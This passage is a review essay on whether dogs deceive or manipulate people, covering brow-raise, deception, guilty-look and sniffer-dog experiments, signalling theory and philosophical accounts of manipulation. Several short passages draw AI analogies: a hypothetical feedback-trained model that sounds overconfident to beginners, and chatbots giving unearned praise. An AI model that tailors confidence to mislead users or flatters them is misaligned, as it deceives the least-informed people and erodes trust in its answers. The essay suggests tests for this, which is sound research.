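In *‘Puppy Dog Eyes’ Are Associated With Eye Movements, Not Communication*, Annika Bremhorst and colleagues found a simpler explanation for the brow raise. They trained 21 dogs, all Labradors except for one Labrador cross, to wait at a booth for food or a toy. The reward came either from a machine or from a woman who sat inside the booth, smiled, sought eye contact and handed it over. If dogs aimed the brow raise at people, they should have made it more often for the woman, but they made it more often for the machine, by somewhere between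 0.4 and 0.9 raises per three-second clip.

The team then coded the dogs' eye movements in some of the clips. Of the 211 moments when a dog moved its eyes or raised its brows, the brows rose without an eye movement in only 13, or 6 per cent. Whenever the eyes moved, the brow was also rising or already tense.

This could explain the Leipzig result. A dog a metre from a standing woman has to look up to see her face, and has no face to look up at when she turns her back. The woman in the booth sat on a low stool, so a dog could watch her while hardly moving its eyes. A dog with only a machine in front of it probably looked around more.

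A weakness of the experiment is that every dog met the machine before the woman and could have grown used to the booth by the time she appeared. Bremhorst and colleagues found no decline over the trials within either condition, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Even if the brow only follows the eyes, the look itself may be a display. A dog may look up at faces because looking up has brought it food.

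Dogs may raise their brows at people only because they are looking up. Researchers could test this by hanging a toy at head height behind a woman with her back turned, so that dogs would look up as often as they do at a face. If the dogs still raised their brows more for the face, eye movements could not fully explain the difference.

The evidence of an audience effect is stronger for other displays. In *Audience effect on domestic dogs’ behavioural displays and facial expressions* (2022), Pedretti, Canori and colleagues let 49 dogs watch food slide out of reach behind clear plastic, either with nobody in sight or with a woman staring at them. Her presence made no significant difference to inner brow raises (p = 0.468), but it increased blinking, nose licking, ear flattening, tail wagging and whining. Levels of the stress hormone cortisol did not differ between the conditions, so general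 stress is an unlikely explanation.

Pedretti, Canori and colleagues (2024) did not find these effects in a later experiment with 46 dogs, reported in *Intra and interspecific audience effect on domestic dogs' behavioural displays*. In that experiment, the person looked at the food instead of the dog. Perhaps dogs make these displays for people who are attending to them. But a stare can also be a mild threat, and dogs may lick their noses or flatten their ears to appease whoever is staring. A dog could do that without any idea of what the person can see.

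### Begging on the street

Owners usually feed pet dogs whether or not they beg well. Free-ranging dogs in India have no owners and live largely on refuse and what people give them, so they have more reason to notice who is likely to feed them.

Biswas, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *An Eye for a Treat*, tested such dogs at 14 sites in West Bengal. An experimenter crushed a biscuit packet to mimic a familiar sound. For the next three minutes, the experimenter either ate biscuits while looking at the dogs, ate while looking at the horizon, or looked at the dogs after a single bite. The researchers report a sample of 650 dogs, but their counts of dogs in groups (550) and alone (145) add up to 695. They called begging active if the dog was within about a metre of the experimenter, and passive if it stayed further back.

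The experimenter's behaviour did not significantly affect passive begging or begging overall. It did affect active begging (χ² = 8.63, p < 0.05), which the researchers report increased when the experimenter ate while looking at the dogs. In a sample this large, however, a χ² of that size means the three conditions account for only about 1 per cent of the variation among dogs. The researchers also counted dogs in the same group separately, though one dog's begging may well have set off another's. The experimenter's sex had a statistically clearer effect on active begging, with dogs begging more from women.

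*Food, Affection and Gaze* (Nandi, Aditya and colleagues, 2025) compared five things a stranger can offer a street dog: a piece of chicken, a biscuit, six strokes, eye contact alone, and the company of someone looking away. The researchers called dogs over and gave each of the 150 that came one of the five, with 30 dogs in each group. A dog that stayed nearby, or came back when called, got the same thing again, up to three times in all.

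Chicken worked best. The odds of a dog getting through more rounds were 11.5 times as high with chicken as with company alone, although the groups were so small that the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 to 45. With biscuits the odds were 3.8 times as high, but that difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for comparing all five groups. Until the third round, stroking produced friendlier behaviour, such as faster wagging and nudging, than company alone. In their summary, Nandi and colleagues describe gaze as a subtle reinforcer, yet dogs that got only eye contact did not differ significantly from dogs that got only company on any measure.

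Learned association can explain both studies. Someone who looks at a dog while eating may be about to share, so a street dog has probably been fed after such looks. A look from a stranger with empty hands is a poorer sign of food. But a dog that understood what people see and intend might behave the same way. To separate the two explanations, researchers need a case in which the dog can't rely on whether it sees a person's eyes and has to work out from its own experience what that person can see.

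### The sausage, the biscuit and the empty box

Marianne Heberlein got the idea for an experiment on deception from watching her own dogs. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Dogs Use Deception to Get Treats, Study Shows*, one of them would sometimes pretend to see something interesting outside, and the other would then give up its sleeping spot. The word "pretend" implies that the dog meant to mislead, but it may only have learned that making a fuss at the window frees the sleeping spot.

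For *Deceptive-like behaviour in dogs (Canis familiaris)* (2017), Heberlein and colleagues tested 27 dogs. Each dog first got to know two strangers. The cooperative partner took food from a bowl and gave it to the dog, while the competitive partner showed the dog the food and then put it in her pocket. The dogs came to prefer the cooperative partner. They also learned to lead a person to a box of food on the command "Show me the food".

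The researchers then showed the dog three covered boxes. One held a sausage, one held a dry biscuit, which the dogs liked less, and one was empty. The dog led one of the partners to a box. The cooperative partner gave it whatever was inside, and the competitive partner kept it. Afterwards the dog could lead its owner to a box and eat anything still in it. A dog that took the competitive partner to the empty box could still get the sausage from its owner. If it took her to the sausage, the most it could get was the biscuit.

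On the first test day, the dogs led the cooperative partner to the sausage more often than chance, and more often than they led the competitive partner there. On the second day, they led the competitive partner to the sausage less often than chance, and to the empty box more often than they led the cooperative partner there. Heberlein and colleagues concluded that dogs can use tactical deception.

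The dogs did mislead the competitive partner, in the sense that she went to a box with nothing in it. But learning by association would produce the same change from the first day to the second. A dog lost the sausage whenever it led her there, but could get it from its owner soon afterwards if it had led her elsewhere. After a few such experiences, a dog could avoid the sausage box when it was with her without any notion of what she believed. Explaining the difference on the first day doesn't require much more, because a dog that expects nothing from someone has little reason to take her to the best box.

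Letting the dog see the competitive partner watch the sausage go into one of the boxes would help to separate the explanations. Leading her to the empty box would then be pointless, because she would already know where the sausage was. A dog that understood this would have no reason to try to mislead her, while a dog that had merely learned to avoid the sausage box in her company would still avoid it.

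### Showing food to people who won't share it

Heberlein, Oberliessen and colleagues (2025) later studied what dogs do when they can't reach food, in *Showing—intentional communication—in dogs (Canis familiaris)*. They hung three boxes from the ceiling, 170 centimetres up, and put a piece of sausage in one while the dog watched. They counted a dog as "showing" a box if it looked at or went to the person and then turned to the box in one continuous movement.

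The first of two experiments tested 21 dogs with their owners, who either watched food being hidden in a box or waited outside. The owner then sat still for a minute. Dogs showed the right box more often, and looked at the owner for longer, if she had been outside. We would expect this if the dogs knew that she didn't know where the food was. But they may instead have learned at home that showing is more useful when their owner has just come in, and the researchers say they can't rule this out. They could test for it by having the owner stay in the room with her view blocked, or leave and watch through a window that the dog knows about.

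The other experiment, with 23 dogs, also used a cooperative and a competitive partner, but this time the competitive partner ate the food herself. The dogs learned this at a bowl on the floor, so they could not learn during training which box to show to whom. In the test, they showed the baited box more to the cooperative partner (p < 0.001) and the empty boxes more to the competitive one (p = 0.03). Most of the dogs that showed the competitive partner an empty box favoured a particular one, which could have led her to the wrong place.

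Heberlein and colleagues think association is a poor explanation here, because the dogs' showing did not change significantly between the test days and because they consider it unlikely that a dog had ever asked a stranger for food and then watched her eat it. The second reason seems weak, since any dog that has begged from dinner guests has probably watched strangers eat food it wanted. The dogs also seem to have learned something during the test, because they looked at the baited box less on the second day than on the first when the competitive partner was present.

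Oddly, the dogs gained nothing by misleading the competitive partner. In the 2017 experiment, their owners came back and gave them the leftover sausage, but in this one they did not. The researchers suggest that the dogs may have expected the leftovers at first, or may have disliked seeing the partner get food that they didn't. The dogs may also have turned away from the sausage when someone who took food was in the room, and ended up facing another box. Repeating the experiment with a competitive partner who had seen the hiding would help test this too. If dogs still showed her the empty boxes, her beliefs probably have little effect on what they do.

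### Do dogs know what people can see?

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a more direct test. An animal tries on two pairs of goggles that differ only in colour, and finds that it can see through one pair but not the other. It then meets someone wearing one of the pairs. Both pairs hide the wearer's eyes, so the animal has to draw on its own experience with the goggles to tell whether the wearer can see.

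Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024) adapted this for 92 pet dogs in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, replacing the goggles with two tunnels. One tunnel was blue and the other yellow, and one had a clear screen inside while the other had an opaque one. The dogs learned which was which, and most of a group of 32 went first to the clear one when they wanted to see what a woman was doing on the other side. But when she looked down a tunnel towards a bucket, these dogs followed her gaze about equally often whether or not she could see through the screen.

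The other 60 dogs had a chance to steal. The woman forbade them to take two pieces of food, one at the end of each tunnel, then hid behind a curtain where she could see only the piece behind the clear screen. A dog that understood this should have gone for the other piece first, but the dogs showed no preference. They did take longer to steal when she was behind the curtain than when she had left the room, so they took account of her presence but apparently not of what she could see.

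Chimpanzees have passed a similar stealing test, and 18-month-old children have passed a version with blindfolds. The dogs may have failed because they lacked motivation. A dog that took one piece could nearly always take the other as well, so it had little to gain from choosing the right order. Lonardo and colleagues suggest repeating the test with the screens in plain view. If dogs then chose the hidden piece, a lack of motivation could not explain why they failed when they had to remember the screens.

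In a master's thesis, *Knowledge attribution in a competitive set-up*, Zhang (2025) tested whether dogs keep track of what a rival knows. A dog saw treats go into two of three bowls, while a human competitor saw only one go in. The competitor then took a treat out of the dog's sight. A dog that had kept track of what the competitor knew should have gone to the bowl that only the dog knew about, but the 25 dogs chose more or less at random and often picked the empty bowl. Sixteen had not reliably learned the task in training, and the screen that blocked the dogs' view may have distracted them, so the result is weak evidence either way.

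Other researchers read the evidence more favourably. Huber and Lonardo (2023), in *Canine perspective-taking*, review an experiment in which a person told 28 dogs not to take some food. The dogs stole it in 41 per cent of trials when both the food and the person were lit, and in 66 per cent when only the person was lit. The dogs seem to have considered whether the person could see the food, not just whether they could see the person. But they may instead have learned that people interfere less in the dark.

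In another experiment in the review, two people pointed to different containers. Both had looked in the same direction while the food was being hidden, but only one could have seen where it went. Dogs preferred to follow that person's pointing from the first trial. Huber (2026), in *Popperian Dogs*, considers this good evidence that dogs take a person's view into account, but he concedes that the informed person may have followed the hiding with small head movements. He also describes dogs that adjusted their stealing when they heard a sound they had learned to associate with a person's presence, though the sound could equally have become a warning in its own right.

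Dogs are good at using people's faces, positions and past behaviour. It is still unclear whether they also represent what people see or believe, but the experiment that did most to remove visible cues found no sign that they do. Association therefore seems the safer explanation for most of the results, including those in which dogs seemed to mislead people.

### Misleading people without understanding them

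If the dogs in the 2017 experiment did learn by association, they misled someone without knowing what she believed. Some definitions still count this as deception. *Catch me if you can*, a study of free-living mice, describes a four-level scheme by the behavioural scientist Robert Mitchell that includes deceptive behaviour learned through conditioning, without any intention to deceive.

Training on human feedback could have a similar result. Suppose that beginners prefer confident answers to medical questions, doctors prefer answers that admit doubt, and the two groups word their questions differently. A model trained on both groups' ratings could learn to sound certain when a question reads like a beginner's and cautious when it reads like a doctor's. It would then mislead the people least able to notice, and it would look as though it had chosen them for that reason, even if it had only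 learned to link a style of question with a style of answer that scores well.

A model might also represent what its users believe, but good performance with different audiences would not show whether it does. To test this, a researcher could borrow the idea of the partner who already knows where the sausage is. She could write a question in a beginner's style but mention in passing that she has read the relevant trials and knows they disagree. If the model still answered with the same confidence, it would probably be responding to her style rather than her knowledge. If it became more cautious, that would be some evidence that it had taken her knowledge into account, though it might only have learned to be careful whenever someone mentions trials.

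## Why do owners misread their dogs?

Dogs can mislead people without any idea of what people believe, partly because people read more into a dog's behaviour than is there. The best-studied case is the guilty look, a lowered posture with averted gaze that owners take as an admission of wrongdoing. For example, an owner comes home to a dog with flattened ears and a low tail, finds rubbish on the kitchen floor, and concludes that the dog knew it had done wrong.

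Most owners believe their dogs feel guilt. Dog Law Reporter's *Do Dogs Display Guilt after Eating Forbidden Hot Dogs?* (2012) cites a 2008 survey in which 74 per cent of dog owners said they recognised guilt in their animals, compared with 36 per cent of horse owners, the next highest group. According to Scientific American's *Do Dogs Feel Guilty?*, the zoologist Konrad Lorenz also believed this, writing of the guilty look that we can "assume with certainty that it hides a guilty conscience".

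### Misdeeds and scolding

At home, a dog that has misbehaved usually also faces an angry owner, so the owner can't tell which of the two the dog is responding to. Alexandra Horowitz, a psychologist at Barnard College, separated them in *Disambiguating the "guilty look"* (2009). In each trial, one of 14 owners told their dog not to eat a treat and left the room. Either the dog then ate the treat or the experimenter took it away. When the owner came back, the experimenter told them what the dog had done, sometimes falsely. Owners scolded their dog if they thought it had eaten the treat and greeted it warmly if they didn't. Because some of the reports were false, some obedient dogs were scolded and some disobedient ones were greeted warmly.

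Horowitz filmed the dogs and counted the behaviours that owners regard as guilty, such as looking away, lowering the head or tail, and offering a paw. The dogs showed more of these behaviours when their owners scolded them than when their owners greeted them. She detected no difference based on whether they had eaten the treat.

The dogs looked guiltiest when their owners scolded them for something they hadn't done. *Are owners' reports of their dogs' 'guilty look' influenced by the dogs' action?* (Ostojić, Tkalčić and Clayton, 2015) suggests that a dog that has eaten forbidden food may expect a scolding, while an obedient dog is surprised by it and so more frightened. The difference could also be chance, since only 14 dogs were tested. If the difference is real, an owner who found a sandwich missing, scolded both of their dogs and blamed the one that looked guiltier would tend to blame the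 wrong dog.

Fourteen dogs are too few to rule out a small effect of the misdeed itself. But the look followed the scolding even when the dog had obeyed, so it's hard to see it as mainly a sign of what the dog did. Many owners object that their dogs look guilty at the front door, before anyone has found the mess or raised their voice. Horowitz's experiment doesn't test their claim, because the owners in it reacted after being told that their dogs had obeyed or disobeyed.

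### Can owners tell before they see the mess?

Hecht, Miklósi and Gácsi (2012), in *Behavioral assessment and owner perceptions of behaviors associated with guilt in dogs*, tested the owners' claim with 64 dogs in Budapest. First they recorded how each dog greeted its owner after a short separation. Then the owner and an experimenter pretended to eat pieces of hot dog from a plate, to establish that the food was for people, and put the plate on a low table. If the dog took any, the owner scolded it. They put the food back, the owner told the dog not to touch it, and they left the dog alone with it for three minutes. When the owner returned, a barrier hid the table, and the owner had to judge from the dog's greeting whether it had eaten the food.

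Of the 54 owners who gave a definite answer, 40 (74 per cent) were right. This is clearly better than guessing, and at first it seems to vindicate them.

But the owners had other evidence besides the greeting. They had just watched their dog with the same plate of food, and a dog that steals in front of its owner will probably steal when alone. The dogs also decided for themselves whether to eat, so an owner who knew the dog was greedy could guess correctly without seeing the greeting. Hecht and colleagues therefore looked separately at dogs that had given mixed evidence, taking the food before their owners forbade it but leaving it alone afterwards. The owners of these dogs did no better than chance.

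John Ensminger and L.E. Papet, who write Dog Law Reporter, doubted that such a selective slice of the data proves anything. They have a point, since a modest ability is harder to detect in a smaller group. But the choice of dogs was sensible, and the video evidence is consistent with the result. Coders who didn't know which dogs had eaten found no significant difference in guilty behaviour between those that had and those that hadn't.

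One result does support the owners. Dogs that had eaten the food while alone showed more guilty behaviour when they greeted their owners afterwards than at the first greeting, before any food had appeared. The obedient dogs showed no such increase. The increase may be a response to the misdeed, but the dogs that stole when alone had probably also stolen earlier and been scolded for it in the same room, which could make any dog warier of the next greeting. Hecht and colleagues accept that repeated scoldings and greetings may have affected the dogs in complicated ways, and they recommend testing dogs at home with a rule the dogs already know.

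Ostojić and colleagues removed the biggest weakness of earlier work by deciding in advance which dogs would eat. They tested 96 dogs in Croatia, mostly at home or in another place the dog knew. The owner put down a piece of food, usually ham, forbade the dog to take it and left. The experimenter then let half the dogs, chosen at random, eat the food, and took it away from the rest. In half of each group, the experimenter put a fresh piece in the same place so that nothing seemed to be missing. The owner came back, watched the dog for ten seconds without speaking to it or touching it, and said whether they thought it had eaten.

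| What happened to the food | Owners who said the dog had eaten it |
|---|---|
| Dog ate it, experimenter replaced it | 15 of 24 |
| Dog ate it, experimenter did not replace it | 11 of 24 |
| Experimenter removed it, then replaced it | 11 of 24 |
| Experimenter removed it and did not replace it | 15 of 24 |

In total, 26 of the 48 owners whose dogs had eaten said their dogs had eaten, but so did 26 of the 48 owners whose dogs hadn't. This means 48 of the 96 owners were right, the number expected by chance. With a sample of this size, the true success rate could be roughly 40 to 60 per cent. Owners might therefore do slightly better than chance, but nowhere near the 74 per cent success rate in Budapest.

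The experiment still differs from leaving a dog alone with the kitchen bin. A missing piece of ham is a much less obvious sign of trouble than rubbish across the floor. Ostojić and colleagues also point out that the experimenter stayed with the dog, which may have made it forget the owner's command. When a dog hesitated to eat, the experimenter tapped the floor beside the food, and the dog could have taken this as permission. Ostojić and colleagues suggest using a machine to deliver and remove the food.

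Hecht's *The Guilty Looking Companion*, in Scientific American, describes a 1970s case in which a dog named Nicki shredded paper when left alone and looked guilty when her owner came home. At a vet's suggestion, the owner shredded some paper herself, went out and came back. Nicki looked guilty anyway. She may have learned that paper on the floor plus an owner at the door meant trouble, whoever had made the mess. This is one dog, but the case shows how owners could be right that the look comes before the scolding and still be wrong about what it means.

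These experiments test whether people can tell from a particular posture what a dog has done. They don't show that dogs feel no guilt, because a dog might feel guilty without adopting the posture, or adopt it out of fear while also feeling guilty. Guilt in the usual sense requires an animal to judge its own conduct against a rule, and nobody has found a way to observe that in a dog. But the results do remove the main evidence owners offer that their dogs feel guilty.

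### How the look could keep itself going

The guilty look is a poor guide to whether a dog has misbehaved, but a feedback loop probably sustains both the look and owners' belief in it. The owner's anger prompts the look, which softens the anger and so gives the dog a reason to do it again. The owner takes the look as a confession, which seems to justify the scolding. A chatbot's apology to an annoyed user might work in a similar way, and Horowitz's design could help test whether it does.

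Researchers have tested some links in this loop much better than others, and the link from anger to the look has the best evidence. Besides Horowitz's experiment, *Post-Conflict Affiliative Behaviors Towards Humans in Domestic Dogs (Canis familiaris)* (Cavalli, Dzik et al., 2016) reports a test in which owners left chicken within reach of 17 dogs, scolded them for eating it, and then stared at them for half a minute. During the stare, the dogs licked their lips 3.4 times, up from 0.5 in the half-minute before the scolding, and held their ears down for 15 seconds, up from 4. They also looked away from the owner for about 4 seconds, which they had hardly done before.

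When the owners went back to ignoring their dogs, these behaviours almost vanished. All the dogs had eaten the chicken, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the misdeed from that of the scolding, as Horowitz's did. But only the owner's attention had changed three minutes later, so the theft can't explain the drop. Cavalli and colleagues left out one dog because the scolding didn't change its behaviour, so their averages make dogs look a little more responsive than they are.

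The evidence that the guilty look softens anger is much weaker. In Hecht's questionnaire, about 59 per cent of owners said the look led them to scold their dogs less, but what people say about their leniency may not match what they do. Cavalli and colleagues cite this questionnaire as their evidence that such behaviour helps dogs avoid punishment. The owners in their own study followed a script, so the dogs had no chance to soften them. Timing real scoldings wouldn't settle the question either, because a gentler scolding probably produces a weaker look. A better test would be to show people film of a dog beside a chewed shoe, with or without the guilty look, and measure how harshly they respond.

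It is well established that owners say they see the guilty look as a confession. In the same questionnaire, 91.8 per cent said that their dogs sometimes behaved guiltily and that this meant the dog knew it had done wrong. None of these researchers measured whether dogs come to show the look more often because it has cut past scoldings short.

People may be rewarding the guilty look without having created it, as with the inner brow raise. Wolves use similar postures with each other to head off conflict, and Hecht suggests that dogs may use them on people for the same purpose. Misreading the look can harm the dog, however. Hecht argues that owners who see guilt stop looking for boredom, fear or anxiety, and that scolding a dog long after the event rarely prevents a repeat. The scolding may instead make the dog more anxious, and so make it look guiltier.

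### Clever Hans and the sniffer dogs

Owners who scold a dog and then read its cringing as a confession are misreading a reaction to their own scolding. The classic example of this kind of mistake is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed if nobody he could see knew the answer. Without meaning to, people tended to tense slightly while he tapped and relax when he reached the right number, and Hans stopped when they relaxed. DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020) note in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior and Performance* that even Pfungst had trouble suppressing his own cues.

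Police dogs raise the same problem with more at stake, because a dog's alert can lead officers to search somebody's car. In 2011, Lisa Lit and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, had 18 dogs trained to find drugs or explosives carry out eight short searches each with their handlers. The researchers told the handlers that in some of the searches a piece of paper marked a target scent. They also hid sausage and tennis balls in some searches to attract the dogs. There were no drugs or explosives anywhere, so every alert was a mistake.

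The handlers reported 225 alerts. The paper markers did not raise the total, but they affected where handlers reported them. Drug Policy Facts' *Drug Detection Dogs* quotes results showing that handlers reported more alerts at places marked with paper, which meant something only to the handlers, than at places where sausage and tennis balls had drawn the dogs.

This could have happened in two ways. The handlers may have slowed down or stared near the paper, and the dogs responded, as Hans did. UC Davis Health (2011) stresses this possibility, describing the results as a sign of dogs' sensitivity to social cues. Or the dogs may have done nothing special, and the handlers saw an alert because they expected one, much as owners see guilt. DeChant and colleagues point out that Lit's team recorded what the handlers called but not what the dogs did, so the experiment can't distinguish the two. The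 second explanation is certainly possible, since handlers interviewed for *Insights from the field* said that a dog's response can be subtle or ambiguous, and that they judge it from the context and their experience with that dog.

DeChant and colleagues then ran a follow-up with 20 professional teams and 39 that compete in scent detection as a sport. Every team searched three areas, and the last had no target. The researchers told about half the handlers that there were exactly two targets in all, and did not tell the others how many there were. In the empty area, the uninformed sport teams searched for 69 seconds longer than the informed ones, and their dogs looked back at their handlers about three times as often. But the uninformed handlers did not call significantly more false alerts. False alerts were common whether or not handlers knew the number: 40 per cent of professional teams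 and 51 per cent of sport teams called at least one in the empty area. Eight of the informed sport handlers had already found both targets by then, and two of them still called another.

This result conflicts with Lit's less than it may seem to. Lit's handlers believed they knew the exact spot, which is a far stronger expectation than handlers have when they don't know how many targets there are. When DeChant and colleagues asked handlers afterwards whether they had expected a target in the last area, the two groups gave similar answers, so the instructions may not have changed expectations much. It's reasonable to conclude that a handler's firm belief about a location can shift the reported alerts, while vaguer beliefs mainly affect how long the team searches.

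People's behaviour can also complicate research on dogs. In *Differences in dogs' and wolves' human-directed greeting behaviour*, Capitain, Wirobski and colleagues (2025) set out to compare the faces of 11 dogs and 11 wolves, all hand-raised at the Wolf Science Center, during a one-minute greeting through a fence. They also filmed the eight women who greeted the animals, and someone who couldn't tell which species each woman was facing coded her expressions.

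The women's faces moved more, and more intensely, when they greeted dogs. They also smiled longer at dogs, though this difference was barely significant (p = 0.043) and came mainly from the women who knew the animals less well. Four of the eight women had raised the animals or worked closely with them for years. Everyone at the centre is supposed to treat the two species as similarly as possible.

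The dogs also stayed closer than the wolves did, wagged their tails more, and raised their inner brows for longer. Capitain and colleagues say they can't tell whether the women were friendlier because the dogs were, or the other way around. They add that some apparent effects of domestication may come from how people have treated the animals throughout their lives. Nearly all comparisons of dogs and wolves have the same problem, because the person knows which animal is which. Asking people to keep a neutral face with both species would help.

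### Judging the scene instead of the dog

People can misread a dog even when they have no influence on it. Holly Molinaro and Clive Wynne of Arizona State University showed this in 2025 with films of Oliver, a 14-year-old dog who belonged to Molinaro's family. Science News' *You might be reading your dog's moods wrong* reports that Molinaro filmed him with her father. Oliver got praise or a treat in some clips, and a reprimand or something that scared him in others.

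American college students watched clips of a dog named Oliver online and rated his mood. According to Faunalytics' *People Judge Dog Emotions By Situations, Not Signals*, they could tell pleasant situations from unpleasant ones when they saw the whole scene. When the researchers, Molinaro and Wynne, removed everything except the dog, the average ratings no longer distinguished the two. In a second experiment, they edited the films so that Oliver appeared to react to something else, such as a treat when he was really reacting to a scolding. The students' ratings depended more on the scene than on Oliver's behaviour. Most students said they had judged by his behaviour, so asking people how they made a judgement may not reveal this kind of error.

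The researchers studied only one dog, Oliver, so their findings may not apply to dogs in general, and his own family might have read him better than strangers did. The researchers also did not establish what he felt. If he looked much the same during praise and reprimands, the students who saw only the dog had no difference to detect. The edited films are stronger evidence, because viewers rated the same behaviour differently in different scenes.

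Owners may misread their dogs partly because of where they look. *How do we read dogs' facial expressions?* (University of Jyväskylä, 2026) describes an eye-tracking experiment in which people concentrated on the eyes of human faces but shifted towards the mouth when they looked at dogs. Watching the mouth helps people spot bared teeth, but they could miss a good deal in the ears. Capitain and colleagues found that dogs and wolves differed most clearly in their ears, which other researchers have linked to stress and uncertainty.

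Experience may not help much either. In Molinaro and Wynne's first experiment, people who had spent more time with dogs were less likely to recognise the negative situations. People in a better mood rated the dog's mood more positively, as if they were projecting their own. But the effect reversed when the same researchers altered people's moods in a later study. Arizona State University's *When you're happy, your dog might look sad* (2025) reports that people put in a good mood tended to rate dogs as sadder, and people put in a bad mood rated them as happier. Wynne calls the question "quite a big mystery". An observer's mood probably affects what they see in a dog, but nobody yet knows in which direction to correct for it.

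## When does a signal that wins approval count as manipulation?

An owner who takes a dog's cringe as an admission of guilt has misread the dog. Whether the dog has also manipulated the owner depends on the definition of manipulation, and biologists, philosophers and lawmakers define it differently. Some definitions include a cuckoo chick whose begging gets other birds to feed it, while others require intent.

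### Cues and signals

A signal, unlike a cue, exists because of its effect on those who receive it. Many biologists use a stricter definition by Maynard Smith and Harper, quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. It requires that the signal evolved because of this effect and that the receivers' response evolved too. Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, give the example of a bird's tail, which isn't a signal because it evolved for flight. But if the tail has grown too long for efficient flight because long tails impress other birds, its length is a signal. Similarly, even if the inner brow raise began as a cue, any increase in it that human care produced would be a signal.

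The definition refers to evolution, so it seems to exclude anything a dog learns or a model picks up in training. But learning also selects behaviour, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, and biologists could revise the definition to include learned signals. A chatbot's compliments would then count as signals if training had made them more common because raters liked them.

### Mind-reading and manipulation

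In 1978, Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued against the idea that animals signal to inform each other. Natural selection favours whatever helps an animal's own survival and reproduction, so Dawkins and Krebs saw a signal as a way to get another animal to do something that benefits the signaller. They even suggested dropping the concept of information.

Krebs and Dawkins (1984), in *Animal signals*, paid more attention to receivers than they had before. They used "mind-reading" to mean predicting what another animal will do from small giveaways, which doesn't require any idea of its mind. Noble (1999), in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, illustrates this with a dog that sees another dog bare its teeth and flees before it is attacked. Mind-reading gives the manipulator, in Krebs and Dawkins' words, "a key with which he can unlock the other's nervous system". Once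 dogs flee from bared teeth, a weak dog can gain by baring its own.

Pets can similarly take advantage of the human caregiving response, and Archer (2011) argues in *Pet keeping* that they manipulate their owners. In this biological sense, an animal can manipulate people without planning to.

### Why receivers keep responding

Searcy and Nowicki find a flaw in the 1978 argument. If signals usually did receivers more harm than good, receivers that ignored them would do better. Once enough receivers ignored them, signalling would no longer benefit the signallers and would die out. So if animals keep responding to a signal, it is probably "honest on average", meaning receivers do better by using it than by ignoring it.

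Such a signal can still be false most of the time. Suppose that responding to a true signal gains the receiver B, responding to a false one costs C, and ignoring signals has no effect. If p is the share of signals that are true, responding pays when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C).

If feeding a hungry dog is worth +9 to its owner and wasting a biscuit is worth −1, the owner should feed a begging dog as long as it is hungry more than one time in ten. Trusting praise for an essay may be riskier. If trusting deserved praise is worth +1 to a student because it saves her some needless revision, and trusting undeserved praise is worth −4 because it leads to a bad mark, she should trust the praise only if it is right more than 80 per cent of the time.

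The average benefit of a response has to include everything that triggers it. People's caregiving response benefits them mainly through their children, so dogs could draw on it for a very long time without making it a disadvantage. Archer adds that environments can change faster than a species' responses to them. Similarly, people who have learned that teachers' praise is usually earned may go on trusting praise from a chatbot that praises nearly everyone.

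Krebs and Dawkins expected conflicts of interest to produce an arms race, with signals growing more extravagant as receivers grew more sceptical. Where both sides gained, they expected quiet signals that took little effort, which they called "conspiratorial whispers". Noble tested this with simple models and computer simulations. Signalling evolved only when it was in both sides' interests, and it took less effort the more clearly those interests aligned. Arms races of extravagant signals never started. But receivers in his models could stop responding whenever that benefited them more, and people may find it harder to stop responding to a puppy.

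### Signals that are hard to fake

Some signals, which biologists call indices, are reliable because a weak animal can't easily produce them. For example, larger animals tend to have longer vocal cords, which make deeper sounds, so a small animal has trouble sounding big. But body size doesn't fully determine pitch, since an animal may grow a larger voice box than others of its size.

Other signals can be faked but aren't worth faking. Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that a peacock's train is believable because it is a burden. In later versions of this "handicap principle", a signal can stay honest if it burdens a weak animal more than a strong one. Begging can be honest for a different reason. Calling may take two chicks the same effort, but the hungrier one gains more from the next meal, so it has more reason to call harder. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather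 than costs* presents a model in which signals can be honest without burdening the signaller, and can even benefit it.

Signals that take little effort to produce often have an arbitrary link to what they mean, and biologists call these conventional signals. Receivers keep them honest by punishing false ones or remembering who sent them. A chatbot's praise is a conventional signal. Calling a bad essay compelling takes no more effort than calling a good one compelling, and the model has no need, such as hunger, that would make true praise more worthwhile than false praise. The honesty of its praise therefore depends largely on whether raters and users mark down praise that the work hasn't earned.

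### Deception with and without intent

Searcy and Nowicki count a signal as deceptive when the receiver responds in a way that would make sense if something false were true, and the response benefits the signaller. A bird that gives an alarm call when there is no predator, then eats the food that the others abandon, has deceived them. If it gained nothing, the call was an error. Biologists call deception defined this way, without reference to beliefs, functional deception. Intentional deception also requires the signaller to mean to create a false belief.

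Searcy and Nowicki consider mental states largely irrelevant for their purposes, because a false alarm should harm the receiver just as much whether or not the caller meant to mislead. That seems right for deciding how far to trust a signal, but it is less helpful for deciding whom to blame, which is often why one person accuses another of manipulation.

### Manipulation between people

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most philosophical accounts into three groups. One group holds that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers little besides subliminal advertising, if that works. A more useful version, from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, treats manipulation as hidden influence, which people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. But most people would call nagging and guilt trips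 manipulative, and those are hard to miss. Extending the account to all non-rational influence would cover them, but it would also count graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs as manipulation.

Other philosophers see manipulation as trickery. The manipulator leads someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, a misplaced emotion or too much attention to something unimportant, as Iago does to Othello. This account explains deception and gaslighting well, but not nagging, since someone can nag a friend into something without tricking them.

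The remaining group treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who makes clear she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient could still refuse, but it would be awkward. Most of these philosophers think pressure is only one kind of manipulation. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition will work and prefers to ask how closely a case resembles the clearest examples.

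### Which accounts require intent

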